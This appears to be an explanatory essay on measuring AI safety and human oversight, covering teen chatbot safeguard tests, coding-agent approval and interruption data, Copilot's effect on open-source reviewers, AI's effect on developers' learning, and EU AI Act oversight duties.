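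Outsiders can run fixed tests without access to a company's logs. For Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched its teen mode in August 2026. They explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, but no alerts arrived. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, includes OpenAI's reply that account links can take hours to work and that most of the tests had probably ended by then. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered an alert. If a safeguard depends on an account's history, tests on new accounts may not show how well it protects a real teenager.

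### Reweighting and random trials

A company can instead reweight its real conversations to a fixed mix of users, as researchers have reweighted crash rates by road type and usage logs by occupation. With the share of vulnerable users fixed at 1%, the hypothetical chatbot's rate is 0.20% in the first three rows of the table and 0.10% in the last, the only row in which the model improved. This method works if the company can tell which users are vulnerable and if vulnerable users in one period resemble those in another.

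Both conditions are doubtful, since a company usually learns that someone is vulnerable only when they mention it. If people start confiding in a friendlier model, some of them move from the "everyone else" group to the vulnerable group, and the rate of harmful conversations in both groups can change even if the model treats each person as before. Classifying users by something recorded before they tried the new model would help.

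A company can avoid having to classify users by randomly assigning them to two versions of a model. It should then compare the number of harmful conversations per person assigned, because one version may lead people to chat more or to leave. If 0.15% of users have harmful conversations, a study needs about 31,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop by half, and about a million in each group to detect a drop of a tenth. OpenAI could easily run a study of either size, but a university would struggle to.

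Such a trial still can't show whether people are better off with a chatbot than without one. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whom people would have asked instead, and some users tell Claude that they can't afford a professional. To find out whether a chatbot helps, researchers would have to offer one to a random group and use surveys to track the wellbeing of everyone in the study, including those who never open it. The result would apply only to people willing to enrol, and an ethical trial might well have to exclude people in crisis, the group the safety figures are about.

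Smaller trials are easier to justify. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that nearly half of teenagers' conversations paused or ended within five minutes of a reminder to take a break, and presented this as a sign that its measures work. Some of those teenagers would have stopped anyway, especially those who had already been chatting for a long time. OpenAI could estimate how many by withholding the reminder from a random half of teenage users for a few weeks.

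## Who checks AI output

With many AI tools, the person who chooses the tool also has to check it. A driver who switches on driver assistance has to watch the road, and a developer who starts a coding agent has to judge whether its work is sound. A chatbot's safeguards miss some bad answers, and then only the user can catch them. People's choices about using AI therefore also determine who oversees it, so the number of mistakes that get through can change even if the AI stays the same.

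Suppose experts at an invented company catch 80% of an AI's errors and novices catch 40%. If e is the share of the checking that experts do, then:

**catch rate = e × 80% + (1 − e) × 40%**

When experts do half of the checking, the company catches 60% of errors. If many experts stop using the tool and their share of the checking falls to one fifth, the company catches 48%. Out of 1,000 errors, 520 now get through instead of 400, a rise of 30%, although nobody has become worse at checking. The AI would have to make 23% fewer errors to offset that rise.

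The company could instead ask its remaining experts to check more. If they are a fifth of the staff and do half of the checking, the catch rate stays at 60%, but each expert checks four times as much as each novice. The experts would have less time for their own work and might check less carefully.

### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve each action before taking it, but users can switch to automatic approval. Approval matters partly because some actions, such as running a command, may never appear in the code that a colleague later reviews, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out. The paper adds that people often pay little attention to permission prompts.

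Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how these habits differ with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of them. Among users with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

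Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they supervise. New users check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. But the company also attributes the rise in automatic approval to accumulating trust, and users can come to trust a tool more than it deserves. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures more sceptically, as showing that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. The interruption rate rose by 80% in relative terms, but experienced users still let 91% of turns run uninterrupted.

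The increase may also disappear if interruptions are counted per action instead of per turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rates how much each user seemed to know about the task. Each prompt set off about 5 actions for novices and about 12 for experts. If new users resemble these novices and experienced users resemble these experts, interruptions fall from 1 per 100 actions (5% ÷ 5) to 0.75 (9% ÷ 12). The comparison is rough because someone can use Claude Code every day and still be a novice at a particular task. But longer turns give people more chances to interrupt, so a higher rate per turn is weak evidence of closer monitoring.

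Many interruptions have nothing to do with mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, users who interrupted the agent were providing missing technical context or corrections 32% of the time. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user had enough help to continue alone. If the same shares apply to experienced users, they correct the agent or give it missing context in only about 3% of turns.

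Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* found low human involvement in 83% of the longest Claude Code turns, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. Some of that difference follows from the definition of a turn, which ends when the user types something. The data also can't separate users who interrupt the agent from users who give it more context.

### Evidence of skilled monitoring

Overseers do more than approve and interrupt an agent's actions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan the work, and continue by verifying what it produces. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who turned corrections they kept repeating into permanent checks. One of them, tired of writing the same review comments, built a program that looks for the problem automatically. A developer with good automatic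 checks can reasonably approve fewer actions by hand. Neither paper shows how many users who approve everything have such checks.

Knowing the subject also seems to help when things go wrong. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts ended with verified success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time and novices 4% of the time. Novices gave up on 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. However, Claude rated users' expertise from the transcripts, partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. People who spotted Claude's mistakes were therefore more likely to be rated as experts, so some of the result comes from how expertise was measured.

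Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that software is unusually easy to test. A lawyer supervising an agent, by contrast, may need as much expertise to check a contract as to write one. The number of interventions also depends on how good the agent is. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

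None of these figures measures how many errors users miss. An employer could measure this by giving developers practice sessions that contain known mistakes and comparing how many they miss with and without automatic approval.

### Users who stay and users who leave

The users with 750 sessions are an unusual group. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026. Reaching 750 sessions in that time required an average of about five a day, weekends included. The study compares these users with everyone who tried the product, including those who soon gave up.

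This could raise the rate of automatic approval even if nobody changes their habits. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new users always approve automatically and 800 never do. If 160 of the first group and 240 of the second keep using the agent, automatic approvers make up 40% of those who stay, twice their original share. To produce the whole increase, automatic approvers would have to be 2.7 times as likely to stay, which is a large difference. But this could easily explain some of the increase, because people for whom the agent works well have reason both to trust it and to keep using it.

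People who stop using an agent may also be better at checking its work. A developer who notices every flaw in the agent's code has more reason to go back to writing code by hand. Anthropic could distinguish changes in users' habits from the effect of some users leaving by following the same users over time and reporting how those who left had behaved beforehand.

### Open-source maintainers after Copilot

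Unlike users of a coding agent, who check work they asked for, open-source maintainers have to check work that other people chose to write with AI. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examines Microsoft's open-source projects after GitHub released a limited preview of Copilot in June 2021.

The preview endorsed five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The researchers compared 1,660 projects written mainly in those languages with 1,095 in other languages, such as C and Java, over the year before and the year after the release. They used the same before-and-after method as the customer support study. In the projects with endorsed languages, developers added 17.7% more lines of code and submitted 4.3% more pull requests than expected from the comparison. Each pull request also needed 2.4% more follow-up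 changes.

They then split 1,699 individual contributors into quarters by how many commits each had made before the preview, and called the most active quarter core developers. The table gives the estimated changes, with several percentages calculated from the paper's coefficients.

| Contributors by earlier activity | Commits | Pull requests | Reviews of pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +43.5% | +17.7% | +1% |
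| Second quarter | +12% | +8% | +1% |
| Third quarter | −4% | +4% | −1% |
| Most active quarter (core) | −19% | +7% | +6.5% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped less experienced people contribute more, and that core developers had to review code when they would otherwise have been writing it. They estimate that each core developer reviewed about 10 more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits.

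### Did Copilot cause the shift?

The evidence that core developers reviewed more is fairly weak. The 6.5% rise could be due to chance (p = 0.086), and some of it may reflect the larger number of pull requests waiting for review. There is better evidence that they reviewed across more projects, about 5% more (p = 0.006).

It is also unclear whether core developers wrote less code. They made fewer commits, but a developer can do that just by saving changes less often. Their pull requests did not fall. The paper estimates a 7% rise that is not statistically significant, which is inconsistent with its statement that each core developer submitted nine fewer a year.

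The pattern across the four quarters could also be regression to the mean, as with the strongest and weakest agents in the Alibaba trial. Comparing core developers in endorsed languages with core developers in other languages would remove this problem, and the researchers write at one point that they analyse each group separately. But the printed equations have no term for how core developers in the other languages changed. If the researchers used those equations, some or all of the 19% fall could be a return to normal activity.

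The researchers also could not see who used Copilot. They believe access during the preview went mainly to employees of Microsoft and GitHub and to maintainers of popular projects. Core developers may therefore have had more access than the occasional contributors whose AI-assisted code was supposedly burdening them. The analysis of individuals included only people active in more than three of the projects, which excludes most real newcomers.

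By contrast, *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024) found that both core and peripheral developers contributed more code after Copilot was introduced, and that core developers' contributions grew more. Consistent with the earlier findings, it also found that coordination became harder, because peripheral developers' code took relatively longer to merge. Xu and colleagues also cite a study in which access to Copilot led developers to do more coding and less project management.

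The finding on rework is more convincing. Projects in the two sets of languages had similar trends before the preview, and a clear gap appeared about six months after it. But 2.4% is small, and reviewers might have asked for more changes because Copilot made changes easier. The tools of 2021 also produced far less code than today's agents. In January 2026, the open-source project cURL stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws after a flood of AI-generated reports took up its reviewers' time.

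### Developers learning a new library

Some of today's novices will have to become the next experts, and how they use AI may affect how much they learn. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A random half could use a GPT-4o-based assistant that could write all the code if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

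According to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, though reports often describe it as scoring 17% lower. It was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill people need most when checking AI output. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

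Participants without AI made more errors during the task (a median of three, compared with one) and had to fix them on their own. Shen and Tamkin suggest that this practice is why those participants did better on the quiz. They also used screen recordings to identify six ways people used the assistant.

| How participants used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
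| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI. According to the paper, these ways of using AI preserve learning. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the stronger or more curious developers may have been the ones who asked for explanations.

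The comparison with the whole group without AI is also too generous, because it sets the better-scoring half of the AI group against everyone in the other group. Scores had a standard deviation of roughly 22 points. If they followed a bell curve, the top half of the group without AI would have averaged about 85%, and the top half of the AI group about 68%, almost exactly what the people who asked for explanations scored. Those people may therefore have lost as much as everyone else but started from a higher level. A trial could test this by randomly telling some people to ask for an explanation before they use any code. Anthropic acknowledges that the analysis doesn't show that these patterns caused the differences in learning.

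The difference between the two randomised groups is much stronger evidence, but it comes from one short task and a quiz taken straight afterwards. The participants had been told to work fast and did not need to know Trio for a job. The trials in Argentina and Texas found no such harm to learning. AI seems more likely to harm learning when it does the part of the task that would have taught the person something.

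Nobody has yet shown that such losses add up over a career. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts practise in a different style from earlier ones, but could not establish that AI was the cause. If the losses last, they will be largest among people who rely on AI most while still learning. On GitHub, newcomers had AI write a larger share of their code than experienced developers did. Telling people not to use AI may not be enough on its own to reduce this reliance. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about a quarter of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway.

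### Do willing users know the tool best?

People who choose to use an AI tool may also be the best people to check its output, because they see its mistakes every day. An expert who refuses to use it may not know which mistakes to look for. In the invented company, where experts now do only a fifth of the checking, novices would need to catch 55% of errors instead of 40% to bring the overall rate back to 60%, and regular use might well teach them to do that.

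Imas describes research by Beane and colleagues, who identify three skills that make developers effective with AI: reading AI-written code quickly, knowing when to trust it and when to verify it, and judging how the pieces fit together. People acquire these skills through years of deliberate practice. This supports the case for willing users, but only if they keep practising that judgement and don't just accept what the AI produces.

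Other evidence suggests that familiarity with AI is not enough to make people good at checking its output. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists who had used AI tools before gained no more from AI than those who had not, and METR's first trial found that developers could misjudge even whether AI was making them faster. Users could become good at catching mistakes that show up quickly, such as code that crashes, but they may never find out that they approved a subtle security flaw.

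A manager can't assume that either enthusiasts or sceptics make better overseers. Testing both groups on the same set of AI outputs, some of them wrong, would be more informative. The test would need to count false alarms as well as missed errors, because someone who rejects everything would catch every mistake but make the tool useless.

### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act regulates who may oversee AI in uses it classes as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Article 14 requires developers to design the systems so that overseers can understand the AI's limitations, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric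 data, the Act generally requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and no later than August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Organisations preparing for the rules should confirm which timetable is in force.

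The Act doesn't specify how many errors an overseer must catch or how a team should mix experts and novices. The invented company's catch rate could fall from 60% to 48% without violating the Act, as long as each overseer had suitable training and authority. Writing software is not in itself a high-risk use, so these duties don't apply to most users of coding agents or most open-source maintainers.

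Anthropic argues that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively, rather than require them to approve every action it takes. Anthropic sells a coding agent and benefits if people can use it with fewer interruptions, but the evidence that people pay little attention to permission prompts supports its argument. The Act doesn't require approval of every action either. To find out whether overseers can intervene effectively, a regulator could ask organisations to test them periodically on known errors and to report the results, along with who now does the checking.
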